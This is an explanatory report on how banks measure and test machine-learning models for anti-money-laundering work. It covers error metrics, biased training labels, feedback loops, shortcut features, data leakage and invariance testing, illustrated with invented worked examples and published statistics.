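# Testing the Reliability and Security of Machine-Learning Systems in Financial Compliance

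## What compliance models do and how their errors are counted

Banks and payment firms have a legal duty to help keep criminal money out of the financial system. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022) divides this duty into two parts, following the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the international standard. A bank must know who its customers are and how much risk they carry. It must also monitor what they do, make limited inquiries and report behaviour that looks suspicious. No bank has the staff to read every payment, so software selects a few cases for people to examine. For decades, it selected them mostly by fixed if-then rules written by experts. Machine-learning models, whose settings come from past data, now select a growing share.

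Compliance models have four main uses. Transaction monitoring searches payments, and patterns of payments, for signs of money laundering or terrorist financing. Dutch banks run it after the payment has gone through, according to the Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, an industry white paper of August 2026. Customer risk rating sorts customers into grades, typically low, medium and high, and banks often use the grade to decide how soon to check a customer's details again. Sanctions and name screening compares the names of customers and payees with official lists of people and companies that the law forbids doing business with. A Russian or Arabic name can be spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet, and many innocent people share a name with a listed one, so a screening system scores how close a match is. Identity verification checks that the person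 opening an account is who they claim to be, now often using phone photographs of their face and passport.

The four uses differ in how easily anyone can check afterwards whether the system was right. Further investigation will usually show whether a customer is the person on the sanctions list. But whether a string of cash deposits was laundering depends on where the cash came from, which the bank may never learn. Most of the difficulties in counting errors therefore come from transaction monitoring, so the examples below use it.

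It is harder to say how many firms rely on models for these tasks than the headline figures suggest. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October 2026, is the fourth survey on the subject by the two main British financial supervisors, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It reports that 86% of 196 responding firms use AI. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), reported 75%, up from 58% in 2022. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the last two rounds, and that the results describe the participants, not the whole sector.

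The 86% also includes firms using any kind of AI, from chatbots to models that detect money laundering. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's digest, reports that generative AI makes up 56% of the systems firms reported, and that operations and IT account for about 31% of deployments. Ten respondents account for 43% of all the systems. The rise from 75% to 86% is therefore weak evidence about compliance models in particular. However, Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* notes that firms in the 2024 round named anti-money laundering and combating fraud among the areas of highest perceived benefit.

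The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU supervisory body, asked a better question in its *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), which went to 85 banks. It asked separately which techniques they use for identity verification, transaction monitoring and customer risk profiling, but had no separate line for sanctions screening. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), an industry survey, puts fraud detection at 58% among uses at pilot stage or beyond, compared with 79% for process automation. Fraud detection is related to laundering detection but differs from it because a defrauded customer complains, while laundering has no such direct victim to report it.

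### From a payment to a report

In an invented example, a restaurant owner pays €8,000 in cash into her business account. The bank's payment system sends the amount, time, place and account number to the monitoring system, which combines them with her customer file.

A program then turns this raw record into features, the numbers a model works on, such as total cash deposited over three months, cash deposits per week, the share of round amounts, and transfers to high-risk countries. Some features indicate low risk, such as payments to government agencies, according to the Dutch Banking Association. A single deposit rarely proves anything, so banks often compute features for a whole account or customer.

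The model converts the features into a score. In Jensen and Iosifidis's notation, a good system estimates F(x) = P(y = 1 | x), the probability that the bank should report a case with features x. The bank picks a threshold ε, and the case becomes an alert when F(x) ≥ ε. If the threshold is 0.90 and the restaurant scores 0.97, an analyst receives the alert, usually with a short explanation of the score. In an example from the Dutch white paper, also with a score of 0.97, cash received over three months contributes 80%, round amounts 15% and cash withdrawals 3%.

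The analyst reads the account history and may ask the owner about her takings. If the cash fits a busy summer, the analyst dismisses the alert. If the analyst finds no convincing innocent explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the national financial intelligence unit, which adds its own information and passes cases that still look suspicious to the police. (Dutch banks file "unusual" activity reports until July 2027, when EU rules change the term.) The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report, and Jensen and Iosifidis observe that the bank generally hears little about the outcome. For the bank, a case therefore normally ends with an analyst's judgement rather than a court verdict.

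A fixed rule, such as the white paper's example of an alert for any cash deposit above €10,000, would not flag the €8,000 deposit, however odd the rest of the account looked. Such rules are easy to explain and audit, but they also produce many false alerts. Jensen and Iosifidis repeat an older estimate that over 98% of money-laundering alarms can be false.

### How models get their scores

A supervised model is trained on past cases, each labeled with a known outcome, such as whether an analyst escalated the case, the bank filed a SAR, or the bank closed the account. None of these labels is a gold standard. In one study that Jensen and Iosifidis review, Colladon and Remondi built a supervised model for an Italian factoring firm, a company that buys other firms' unpaid invoices. The labels recorded whether each of 288 clients had a connection to a money-laundering trial, and the model predicted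 the label from the client's place in the network of payments.

An unsupervised model works without labels, grouping similar customers or flagging those unlike any others. In another study from the same review, Paula and colleagues trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct the records of 819,990 Brazilian export firms. The network reconstructs unusual firms less accurately than ordinary ones, so the reconstruction error serves as a risk score. The method identified 20 high-risk firms, and outside experts confirmed that some of them were fraudulent.

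Evaluations of unsupervised models tend to show little more than that some of the flagged cases were fraudulent. Without labels, nobody can tell how many fraudulent firms the network missed. The Dutch Banking Association adds that unusual behaviour often turns out to be harmless, so these models generally raise more false alarms than supervised ones. But they can detect a scheme the bank has no past examples of, provided the features happen to reflect it, so many banks will want both kinds of model.

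Banks also choose whether a model raises alerts or closes them. An alert-generating model scores every customer in its scope and raises alerts. An alert-closing model, which the industry calls a triage or noise-reduction model, scores alerts that rules have already raised. It is trained on old alerts and their outcomes, and the bank closes, without analyst review, any new alert that scores below a set probability.

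When an alert-generating model raises a false alarm, an analyst opens the case and corrects the mistake, which takes some working time. When it misses a case, a rule or another model may still flag the customer. An alert-closing model makes its worst error later in the process, when a rule has correctly flagged a case and the model removes it from the queue before an analyst sees it. No analyst records an outcome, so the bank's ordinary figures don't show the error. The white paper reports that staff check closed alerts at random, and those checks are the main chance of noticing it.

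### Precision, recall and the trouble with accuracy

The running example is an invented bank with 1,000,000 customers. Of these, 1,000 are investigation-worthy, meaning that a competent analyst with full information would escalate them. The bank's model raises 5,000 alerts, each for a different customer, and 600 of those customers are investigation-worthy.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
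| Investigation-worthy | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Not investigation-worthy | 4,400 | 994,600 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision, the share of alerts that are investigation-worthy, is 600 / 5,000 = 12%. Recall, the share of investigation-worthy cases that became alerts, is 600 / 1,000 = 60%. Accuracy, the share of all customers the model put on the correct side of the threshold, is (600 + 994,600) / 1,000,000 = 99.52%.

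The last figure, accuracy, is high but almost worthless. A model that never raises an alert is right about 999,000 of 1,000,000 customers, so its accuracy is 99.9%. That is higher than the working model's accuracy, even though it finds none of the customers it should flag. Any measure that gives full credit for each ordinary customer left alone has this flaw when the cases sought are rare, and in this field they are very rare. Fan, Shar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Approaches for Anti-Money Laundering on Mobile Transactions*, tested their method on data in which the share of laundering records was as low as 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

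At a precision of 12%, 88% of analysts' reviews are of customers who did nothing worth escalating. But customers worth investigating are so rare that a random sample of 5,000 customers would include only about five, a precision of 0.1%. The model therefore does 120 times better than chance.

Precision and recall both depend on the threshold. If the bank raises it until only 1,000 alerts remain, 300 of them worthy, precision rises to 30% and recall drops to 30%. If the bank lowers it until there are 20,000 alerts, 800 of them worthy, recall rises to 80% and precision falls to 4%. Going from 5,000 to 20,000 alerts finds 200 more worthy cases but requires 15,000 more reviews, or 75 per additional case. Whether the extra cases justify the extra reviews depends on the bank's staff and appetite for risk, and can't be decided from statistics alone.

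To compare models before choosing a threshold, developers plot precision against recall at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve (PR-AUC). A perfect model scores 1, while a model that scores customers at random gets roughly the share of worthy cases in the data, here 0.001. The better-known area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) uses a plot of recall against the share of ordinary customers who draw a false alarm. That share looks negligible in the running example (4,400 / 999,000, or 0.44%), but reviewing those false alarms takes up most of the analysts' week. The Dutch Banking Association prefers PR-AUC for this reason.

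PR-AUC also has limits. Its baseline falls as suspicious cases become rarer, so a score from a data set where one record in 50 is suspicious cannot be compared with a score from one where the rate is one in 2,000. It also summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a bank uses only one. Two models with equal areas can differ considerably at that threshold, so the white paper recommends that developers also report precision and recall there.

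Recall counts every missed case equally. The 400 misses in the example could be minor tax evasion cases, or they could include the bank's only terrorist financier. The white paper recommends reviewing the severity of missed cases alongside the percentage. A larger problem is that recall is hard to measure. The example stipulates that 1,000 of the bank's customers warrant investigation, but a real bank doesn't know this number. It can measure precision from its analysts' daily work, but it can only estimate recall because it has no outcomes for customers who never became alerts.

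Suppose the bank in the running example adds a model that closes 3,000 of its 5,000 alerts, including 30 that were worth investigating. Analysts now open 2,000 alerts and find 570 worth investigating. Precision rises from 12% to 28.5% and the workload falls by 60%, while recall falls only from 60% to 57%. Many compliance managers would accept that tradeoff, and they could be right to. The Dutch Banking Association calls a standard of "no SAR left behind" unrealistic and asks for a net improvement instead. But analysts would have opened those 30 cases without the model. A colleague who rechecks 100 closed alerts at random should expect to find one of the 30, and has more than a one-in-three chance of finding none.

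### Two questions about any such system

These measures count errors on past data, against whatever the bank has chosen to treat as the correct answer. They don't show whether the system has learned to detect what it was built to find, or whether it keeps working when someone attacks it by changing their own behaviour, tampering with its data or deceiving its camera.

A system can pass a reliability test and fail a security test, or the reverse. For example, a model might compare a business's cash deposits with the turnover it declared when it opened the account. A gap between the two is a real sign of laundering, and the model finds most of the launderers in honestly labelled past cases. But the customer supplies the turnover figure, so anyone who understands the model can influence the score.

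A model could rely mainly on which team of analysts the bank assigned to the account. If one team reports nearly everything it reviews, its customers will have many more SARs on file, and the model will predict SARs rather well. Customers would find the score very hard to manipulate because they don't know their team and can't change it, but the score would not indicate who is laundering money.

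## Whether the training label matches what the law wants found

Banks have no label that records whether a customer launders money. Their labels record what their own staff did, and the Dutch Banking Association writes that none of these is a gold standard for transaction monitoring. It adds that labels do not necessarily become more accurate or more useful as a bank moves from internal escalations to suspicious activity reports (SARs) to account closures. A bank thinks harder before closing an account than before escalating an alert, but some guilty customers drop out at each step and are then labelled innocent.

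### From the crime to the conviction

| From | To | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Grounds for suspicion | Laundering that looks ordinary in the payments this bank can see |
| Grounds for suspicion | Alert | Behaviour that no rule or model looks for, or that scores below the threshold |
| Alert | Escalation | Cases that an analyst closes after a short check |
| Escalation | SAR | Cases with an innocent-sounding explanation, true or not |
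| SAR | Investigation | Reports outside the authorities' priorities, or beyond what their staff can handle |
| Investigation | Conviction | Cases without enough evidence |

Innocent customers also enter this chain, mostly at the alert, and the later steps remove many of them. A conviction is therefore the label least likely to be applied to an innocent customer. But convictions are few, come long after the payments, and reflect which cases the police chose to pursue.

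*Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) uses data from DNB, Norway's largest bank, and gives a rare view of what happens between an alert and a report. The training data contain 14,385 transactions that had raised an alert. Staff dismissed 12,746 of them after a simplified check. The other 1,639 went to experienced investigators, who reported 603 to the authorities. The researchers kept only one alerted transaction per case, so these shares describe the data set, not the bank's workload.

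### What the authorities do with the reports

FIU-the Netherlands, the Dutch financial intelligence unit, received over 3 million reports of unusual transactions in 2025 (*2025 Annual review*, 2026). That year it declared 92,043 transactions suspicious, equal to about 3% of the number received, and passed them to investigators. Of those, 47,047 concerned people whom the investigation services had already registered as suspects.

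About 60% of the reports were filed because a transaction met a fixed legal criterion, such as a credit card payment above €15,000. These reports required no suspicion, so it would be wrong to conclude that 97% of all reports were mistakes. The other 40% were based on suspicion, and by the unit's own breakdown they supplied about 87% of the transactions it declared suspicious. That means the unit declared roughly 7% of the suspicion-based reports suspicious, compared with under 1% of the others. The comparison is crude, because one bank may report a hundred transfers as a single transaction while another files a hundred reports. Still, if a bank trained a model to predict which transactions are reported, without separating the two kinds of report, the model would partly learn to detect fixed criteria such as the €15,000 threshold.

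Other countries' figures are harder to interpret. The *Annual Report 2025* of MROS, the Swiss financial intelligence unit, lists 21,087 SARs received and 1,375 cases sent to prosecutors. The ratio of the two would be misleading because a case may combine several SARs from different years. *Reports of suspicion surge by 40% in Germany* (Boffa, 2026) reports that firms in Germany filed 374,693 reports in 2025, 41% more than the year before, while the German unit sent sharply fewer analyses to law enforcement. PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the same divergence. Neither German figure shows whether money laundering increased.

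FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit, counts 4.8 million SARs in its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Its evidence of their use is the share of investigations linked to reports, not the share of reports that led to investigations. At IRS Criminal Investigation, 88.6% of the cases opened that year had at least one report on file about the main subject. But only 11.7% of investigations originated from a report, and 89.3% of those came from a SAR, so SARs started about one investigation in ten.

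In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, published by the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) argues that most reports therefore help only after the police have noticed a crime by other means. His headline comparison is weak because three-quarters of the 28.7 million are routine reports of large cash transactions, and the 275 is an estimate for a single agency. But he is right to distinguish reports that open an investigation from those an investigator looks up later. This matters for labels because the bank may have found something new in the first case, while in the second it had only noticed someone the police also noticed.

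A bank cannot tell from any of these figures which of its own SARs were right, and for a long time even FinCEN had little information on this. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) reports that the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, found that law enforcement agencies gave FinCEN only limited data on how they used the reports.

### Three faults in a label

A label can differ from the intended target even when staff record it perfectly. Dutch credit card companies filed 10,771 reports in 2023 and over 420,000 in 2024 because the Dutch central bank had told them to report all forms of fraud, including past cases where necessary. A model trained on the 2023 reports would have learned to find different things from one trained on the 2024 reports. Account closure has a similar weakness as a label, since it depends partly on how much risk the bank is willing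 to carry. In one study that Jensen and Iosifidis review, Rambharat and Tschirhart modelled the risk grades that an American institution had given to 494 clients. Such a model can learn how the institution grades clients, but those grades may not track who launders money.

A label can also record the bank's decision incorrectly. An analyst may pick the wrong closing code, the bank may extract its training data a week before a colleague files the SAR, or someone may corrupt labels on purpose. Even correct labels can conflict, because a bank may report a customer in March and clear the same customer in June. Jullum and colleagues modelled single transactions, so they did not have to choose one verdict per customer.

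The most serious fault for transaction monitoring is usually selective labelling, in which labels exist only for the cases someone chose to examine. Banks investigate the customers who look most suspicious, which is a sensible way to catch criminals, but it means the labels reflect where the bank looked.

Two more studies in Jensen and Iosifidis's review show how serious this problem can be. Badal-Valero and colleagues studied 335 suppliers of a company that was on trial for money laundering. Investigators had identified 23 as colluders, and the study treated the other 312, whom nobody had investigated, as honest. They hoped the model would reveal any hidden colluders by classifying them as colluders despite their honest labels. This can work if the hidden colluders resemble the 23, but it will miss those who colluded differently. González and Velásquez studied false invoicing among 582,161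 Chilean firms but had labels for only 1,692 of them, or 0.3%. A neural network did best on the labelled firms, but whether it would also do best on the rest depends on how those 1,692 came to be labelled.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled cases

Suppose, generously, that every SAR on file is justified, and that the only fault is that many worthy cases have none. The data then consist of some known positives and a great mass of unlabelled customers, most of them innocent. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabelled learning. For a customer with features x,

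P(labelled | x) = P(labelled | worthy, x) · P(worthy | x).

The first factor on the right is the chance that a worthy customer with these features gets a label. If that chance is the same for every worthy customer, it is a constant c, and

P(labelled | x) = c · P(worthy | x).

If this were true, a model that predicts the labels well would rank all customers in the right order of worthiness. Its scores would be too low by the factor c, but a bank that knew c could correct them by dividing by c. A shortage of labels would make the model less precise but would not bias it.

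The simplification holds only if worthy cases get their labels at random, which they don't in a bank. A worthy customer normally gets a label after a rule or model raises an alert and an analyst acts on it. The alert depends on the customer's features, often the same ones the new model uses, so the chance of a label varies with x by design.

In the running example, half of the bank's 1,000 worthy cases use cash and half do not. The old rules were based mainly on cash use, and they labeled 400 of the 500 cash cases but only 20 of the other 500. A worthy case therefore has an 80% chance of being labeled if it uses cash and a 4% chance if it does not. A customer who uses no cash and has a 50% chance of being worthy has a 0.50 × 0.04 = 2% chance of being labeled. A cash customer with a 2.5% chance of being worthy has the same chance, since 0.025 × 0.80 = 2%. A model that predicted the chance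 of a label perfectly would give these two customers equal scores.

The same skew spoils the test. The bank's new model finds 95% of the worthy cash cases and 25% of the others:

| | Worthy cases | Found | Labelled cases | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 500 | 475 | 400 | 380 |
| No cash | 500 | 125 | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 420 | 385 |

True recall is 60%, but measured recall is 92% (385 of 420). The table assumes that, within each group, the model finds labelled and unlabelled cases equally often. The gap comes from which cases were labelled, not how many. If the same 420 labels had been assigned at random, about 210 in each group, measured recall would also have been 60%. The 92% correctly measures how well the new model reproduces the old rules' results.

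If the bank knew the two chances, it could correct the figure by weighting each label by one over its chance. Each cash label would then count for 1.25 cases and every other label for 25, which would bring recall back to 60%. But the bank does not know the 0.04, because it has never examined the customers without labels. The correction is also sensitive to single labels, since finding six of the 20 non-cash labels instead of five would have raised the estimate by 2.5 percentage points. Nor can it account for cases where the old rules had no chance of raising an alert, because those cases have no labels to weight.

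The generous assumption at the start also matters. If one in 2,000 of the 999,000 ordinary customers had an unjustified SAR, the file would gain about 500 false positives, more than its 420 true positives.

### When a model's alerts become its next labels

Suppose the model replaces the old rules. Over the next year it raises alerts on 475 worthy cash customers and 125 worthy customers outside cash, and analysts correctly file a SAR on each. The new labels are better balanced than the old ones, with 125 of 600 from outside cash compared with 20 of 420, so feedback does not always make matters worse. But the other 375 worthy non-cash customers drew no alert, so nobody examined them, and the next training file will probably list them as ordinary customers. The retrained model would then have 375 examples of such behaviour labelled as innocent.

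Measured recall also becomes meaningless, because every new positive label began as one of the model's alerts. On those labels the model has found 600 of 600, so the bank can report a recall of 100% while the true figure is still 60%.

The loop does more damage when the bank cuts its alerts. If the bank raises the threshold to save analysts' time, the cases just above the old threshold drop out first. Many of these will be non-cash cases, because this bank's model scores them lower. They disappear from the next year's labels, and the next model is likely to score similar customers even lower.

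In its discussion of fairness between groups of customers, the Dutch Banking Association warns that supervised models trained on biased history can create feedback loops that strengthen the bias. It also suggests periodic retraining on recent alert data. Both points are reasonable, but a bank that retrains this way without any labels from outside its alerts creates such a feedback loop.

If a model closes alerts and the bank stores them as "not suspicious", the model's own decisions become its training labels. Storing these alerts under a separate code for "not examined" would prevent this.

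The loop can also arise through the model's features. Jullum and colleagues gave their model 18 variables that summarize how often the sender's and receiver's earlier transactions had led to an alert, a case or a report. Repeated suspicion can reflect real risk, but it can also result from old rules that kept picking the same kind of customer. Their experiment varied the training cases but not these variables, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

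### An experiment with the labels at DNB

The experiment did vary the negatives, the examples treated as innocent. The positives were always reported transactions. Some negatives were alerts and cases that DNB's staff had looked at and not reported. Others were "normal" transactions, drawn at random from those that had raised no alert. The researchers trained one model on both kinds of negative and two others on one kind each, always with 13,782 transactions in total. They trained on data from April 2014 to June 2016 and tested on the following six months, which contained 147 reported transactions.

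| Negatives in training | AUROC, all test transactions | AUROC, alerted transactions only | Share to review to find 95% of reported ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 0.907 | 0.822 | 31.5% |
| Normal transactions only | 0.852 | 0.706 | 37.3% |
| Dismissed alerts and cases only | 0.872 | 0.819 | 45.2% |

Many earlier studies had used only random customers as negatives. The table shows that a model trained this way scores dismissed alerts far too high, because they resemble reported transactions. Leaving out the normal transactions did not hurt performance on alerted transactions but did on the full test set. The second result is less certain because the 90% confidence intervals for the two AUROCs, 0.907 and 0.872, just overlap, so the difference does not meet the researchers' own standard for significance.

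They also compared the best of these models with DNB's existing process and found that the model could identify 95% of the reported transactions with 36% fewer reviews. This is good evidence that the model can save work. The comparison couldn't test whether it finds launderers DNB had missed, because a transaction counted as a success only if DNB had already reported it.

The normal transactions raise a related problem, because nobody had investigated them. Even if few of them are mislabelled overall, the error rate can be very high for one kind of crime. In the running example, the old rules left 580 worthy cases among 999,580 unlabelled customers. That is an error rate of 0.06%, which supports the usual defence that a random transaction is almost certainly innocent. But 480 of the 580 cases use no cash, so 96% of all worthy non-cash cases have the wrong label.

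Experiments like this one need a bank's confidential records, and Jensen and Iosifidis call the lack of public data sets a major challenge for the field.

### Which remedies address which fault

A bank can address selective labelling directly with random audits, in which it investigates customers chosen at random, whatever their scores. With the new model in use, 400 worthy cases remain among the 995,000 customers without alerts, so an audit of 2,500 of them would be expected to find only one. Audits are therefore more useful for estimating recall than for supplying training examples, although a bank can improve the yield by sampling at random within a neglected group, such as businesses that move large sums without cash. The Dutch Banking Association also points out that staff often review sampled cases by a shorter procedure, for example without contacting the customer. The resulting labels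 mean something slightly different from those of full investigations, so a small audit with full investigations may be more useful than a large one without them.

Testing a model against several types of label helps show what a label means. If the model predicts SARs well but account closures badly, testers should find out why. But escalations, SARs and many closures come from the same alerts, so agreement among them is weak evidence about customers nobody examined. Labels that originate outside the bank are more valuable. For example, FinCEN passes on requests from law enforcement to find the accounts of people under reasonable suspicion. In the 2025 fiscal year it sent 1,065 such requests covering 6,883 subjects, and financial institutions returned 64,259 positive responses. Where the law permits this use, a bank can check how its model scored those customers before the request. These labels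 are also selective, because police choose whom to investigate, but that choice doesn't follow the bank's own rules.

In a blind second review, another analyst judges the case without seeing the first verdict or the model's score. This finds careless and inconsistent decisions, but a high overall agreement rate can be misleading. Two analysts who each escalated 12% of alerts at random would still agree on 79% of them, because both dismiss most alerts. Agreement on the escalated cases is more informative. The review still misses errors that both analysts make by following the same mistaken instruction, and it does not cover cases that raised no alert.

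Feedback from the authorities could in principle show which SARs were useful, but banks mostly get general feedback. In August 2025 MROS published its first "negative typologies", simplified illustrations of recurring weaknesses in SARs. These may help banks write better reports, but they don't show which past SARs were useful. Case-by-case feedback would also need careful handling. FIU-the Netherlands attributes part of the 2025 fall in its own case files to the departure of experienced investigators and the time spent training new ones. A SAR that led nowhere that year may therefore have been sound, and a bank that relabelled it as a false alarm could be training its model on a wrong label.

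### The reply that a SAR is what the law requires

Jullum and colleagues answer much of this by arguing that a bank's task under Norwegian law, unlike a court's, is to judge whether transactions are suspicious and report the ones that are. Whether a report later leads to a lawsuit is in principle not the bank's concern. On this view, a model that predicts reporting predicts the right thing, and the missing convictions do not matter.

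The reply succeeds against anyone who demands proof of guilt as a label. It also largely succeeds for alert-closing models, which are trained on the same kind of case they will score. If the analysts' decisions were sound and the rules have not changed much, "would an analyst have filed a SAR?" is close to the right question. The bank must still send some low-scoring alerts to analysts, or its later labels will come only from higher-scoring ones.

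The reply fails for alert-generating models because of what the law requires. The Dutch Banking Association cites the EU regulation that applies from July 2027, under which firms should report all suspicious transactions, including attempted ones, whatever the amount. That duty covers the 480 non-cash customers whom the old rules left unlabelled as well as the 400 cash customers they found. The label records the SARs the bank filed rather than those it should have filed under the law.

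## Whether the model learned the risk or a shortcut

Even if a bank accepts its SAR labels, faults included, and its model predicts them well, it still matters which features the model uses. Training picks out whatever features predict the labels in past data. Some of those features may be shortcuts, meaning that they predict the label without being signs of laundering.

A branch code can become a shortcut if it reveals which team of analysts handles a customer's alerts. Suppose the team for branch 14 escalates 30% of its alerts and the team for all other branches escalates 10%. The model will then score customers of branch 14 higher even if they are no riskier than other customers, and analysts will spend too much time on them and too little on everyone else.

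Leakage occurs when training or test data contains information that the bank would not have when it uses the model. For example, staff may fill in a field called "source of funds checked" only during an investigation. In last year's data, an entry there predicts a SAR very well. But the field is empty for a customer nobody has investigated, so the model loses its best feature as soon as the bank starts using it. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) reports an extreme case. Its data set, which is simulated despite the paper's title, has a column that names the laundering method, with 17 possible values for laundering transactions. A model could detect laundering almost entirely from this column, so the researchers removed it.

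Underspecification means that training can produce several models that score about the same in testing but behave differently in use. One model might rely on the gap between a firm's cash deposits and its declared turnover, and another on the branch code. Both might reach a PR-AUC of 0.30, so the test would give the bank no reason to prefer either. If the bank then merges its two teams of analysts, the first model will perform much as before, but the second will get worse.

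Developers can look for this by training the same model several times with different random starting values and comparing the alerts, not just the scores. If two versions each raise 5,000 alerts but share only 3,500, the first version flags 1,500 customers only because of its starting values.

Two versions of a model can have nearly the same average score but raise different numbers of alerts. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a system for monitoring instant payments that was tested on simulated data. Converting one finished model to another file format changed the average score by less than one ten-millionth. But the alert threshold was only about 0.0004, and the number of alerts rose by 12%, from 6,458 to 7,232. Testers should therefore examine the version that the bank will run.

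### Keeping the answers out of the test

Randomly splitting transactions into training and test data usually overstates the model's performance. If a reported customer has 40 transactions and the developer holds out a quarter, about 30 go into training and 10 into the test. The model can learn that an account with a certain opening date and declared turnover belongs to a reported customer, and then classify the 10 test transactions correctly without having learned anything about laundering.

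The Dutch Banking Association therefore recommends keeping all of a client's transactions in the same subset. For a similar reason, Altman, Blanuša and colleagues (2023) left account numbers out of their features in *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models*, although other fields can identify an account almost as well. Some studies have no separate test data. Jensen and Iosifidis's review describes one by Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues, who fitted decision trees to 181 clients of a Mexican institution and did not test them on any others. The trees may describe those clients, but the study provides no evidence of how they would perform on new ones.

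A split by date trains the model on earlier months and tests it on later ones. This is closer to real use than a split by customer, because most of next month's customers already have accounts at the bank. The split by customer is a better test of whether the model could find a launderer with no history in the training data. A developer can combine the two by training on half the customers up to June and testing on the other half from July, but this leaves half the labelled cases unused, which is a serious loss where labels are scarce. A bank with 420 labelled cases spread evenly over customers and months would train on about 105, test on about 105 and leave the other 210 unused. A small bank may do better to run the two splits separately.

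The date of a label also matters, because a SAR filed in September about a payment in May cannot be used to train a model in June. Abolfadl used a label for training only if the decision behind it came before the cutoff, and left a one-day gap between the training and test periods. The planned gap was 30 days, but that would have removed 79% of the usable data.

Checking every feature for leakage by reading the code is slow and unreliable, so Abolfadl automated part of it. For a payment at time t, a program computes the feature, replaces every event at or after t with different events, and computes the feature again. The two values should be identical:

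f(payment, all events) = f(payment, events before t).

If they differ, information from the future got in, and the tester can detect this without knowing how it happened. This test, together with a check that the batch and live versions of each feature agree, found three faults that code review had missed. The system counted one earlier payment instead of zero for an account's first payment. The live system mixed up an account's incoming and outgoing histories. Payments made in the same millisecond as the scored payment were counted as earlier ones. Abolfadl says all three would have inflated the results. That is clear for the third, but the first two look more like wrong counts than leaks of future information.

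The method needs dated events. If staff raise a customer's risk grade after an investigation and overwrite the old grade, the file no longer shows what the bank knew on the day of the payment, and the test would not detect that the new grade leaks later information.

### Changing one input at a time

Splitting the data cleanly does not reveal that the model relies on the branch code, because the two teams had the same habits in the training and test months. To detect this reliance, the tester has to alter the features.

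To test whether the model relies on the branch code, the bank can delete the code, retrain the model and compare the results. If PR-AUC barely changes, the old model may have made little use of the code, or the new one may be using a substitute, such as the customer's postcode or the account manager's staff number. Removing the whole group of related features at once is safer. A sharp fall in PR-AUC is also ambiguous, because the labels contain the branch effect and a model without the code will predict them less well even if it detects more launderers. To compare the two models fairly, the bank needs labels that don't depend on the branch, for example from a blind second review in which cases are assigned to analysts at random.

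An invariance test changes an input that should not affect the model's score and checks whether the score changes. In an invented example, a customer of branch 14 scores 0.71, which is above the threshold of 0.50, so an analyst receives an alert. The tester copies the record, changes only the branch code, from 14 to 22, and scores the copy with the same model. The copy scores 0.38, which is too low to trigger an alert. The branch code accounts for the whole difference of 0.33, since nothing else in the record changed.

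A result for one customer may not hold for others, so the tester repeats the change for all 400 alerts from branch 14. If 180 of them drop below the threshold, 45% of that branch's alerts depend on the code. Giving code 14 to customers of other branches is equally useful, since it shows how many of them have no alert only because they bank elsewhere.

This shows that the model uses the branch code, but not that it is wrong to. Branch 14 might be in a border town with a real smuggling problem. The bank can check by sending a random half of the branch's alerts to the other team. If that team escalates about 10% of them, the difference came from the analysts, and if it escalates about 30%, the difference came from the customers.

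A passed invariance test is weaker evidence than a failed one. If the postcode carries the same information as the branch code, changing only the branch code may leave the score the same even if the model relies on that information. The altered record may also be unrealistic, such as a customer who lives in one city and banks at a small branch in another. The training data contains few such customers, so the model's score may be close to arbitrary.

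A direction test raises a known sign of risk and checks that the score does not fall. The tester might double a restaurant's monthly cash deposits from €8,000 to €16,000 without changing its declared turnover. The tester must also update every feature that depends on the deposits, such as the share of cash in total income, to keep the record consistent. If the score falls from 0.62 to 0.55, the model may have learned that large cash deposits usually come from supermarkets, which rarely get reported. The Dutch Banking Association notes that developers can build the model so that the score moves in only one direction as a given feature rises. This constraint guarantees that the model passes the test, but it is sensible only where experts agree about the direction. More cash is not always more suspicious, and a market stall that suddenly stops depositing cash may also need review.

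### Shapley values and alerts per risk

Testers must suspect a feature before they can check it with an invariance or direction test. Shapley values, a method from game theory, can help them find suspect features by dividing a customer's score among all the features. The method starts from the average score and adds the features one at a time. A feature's contribution is the change in the score when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features.

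Take the customer with the score of 0.71 and suppose the model has only two features, cash deposits and branch code. Write v for the model's expected score when it knows only some of the features:

| Features known | Expected score v |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Cash only | 0.41 |
| Branch only | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.71 |

If cash comes first, it adds 0.36 and branch then adds 0.30. If branch comes first, it adds 0.10 and cash then adds 0.56. Averaging the two orders gives

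cash: (0.36 + 0.56) / 2 = 0.46

branch: (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20.

The two contributions sum to 0.66, the gap between the customer's score and the average. A branch code that contributes 0.20 to a laundering score is worth investigating.

The Dutch Banking Association recommends using these contributions to check which crimes a model covers. A bank first maps each feature to a risk in its risk assessment. For example, it might map weekly cash deposits to structuring, which is the splitting of cash into small amounts. It then computes the contributions for every alert, adds them up by risk and divides each total by the threshold. The result is roughly the number of alerts that each risk accounts for.

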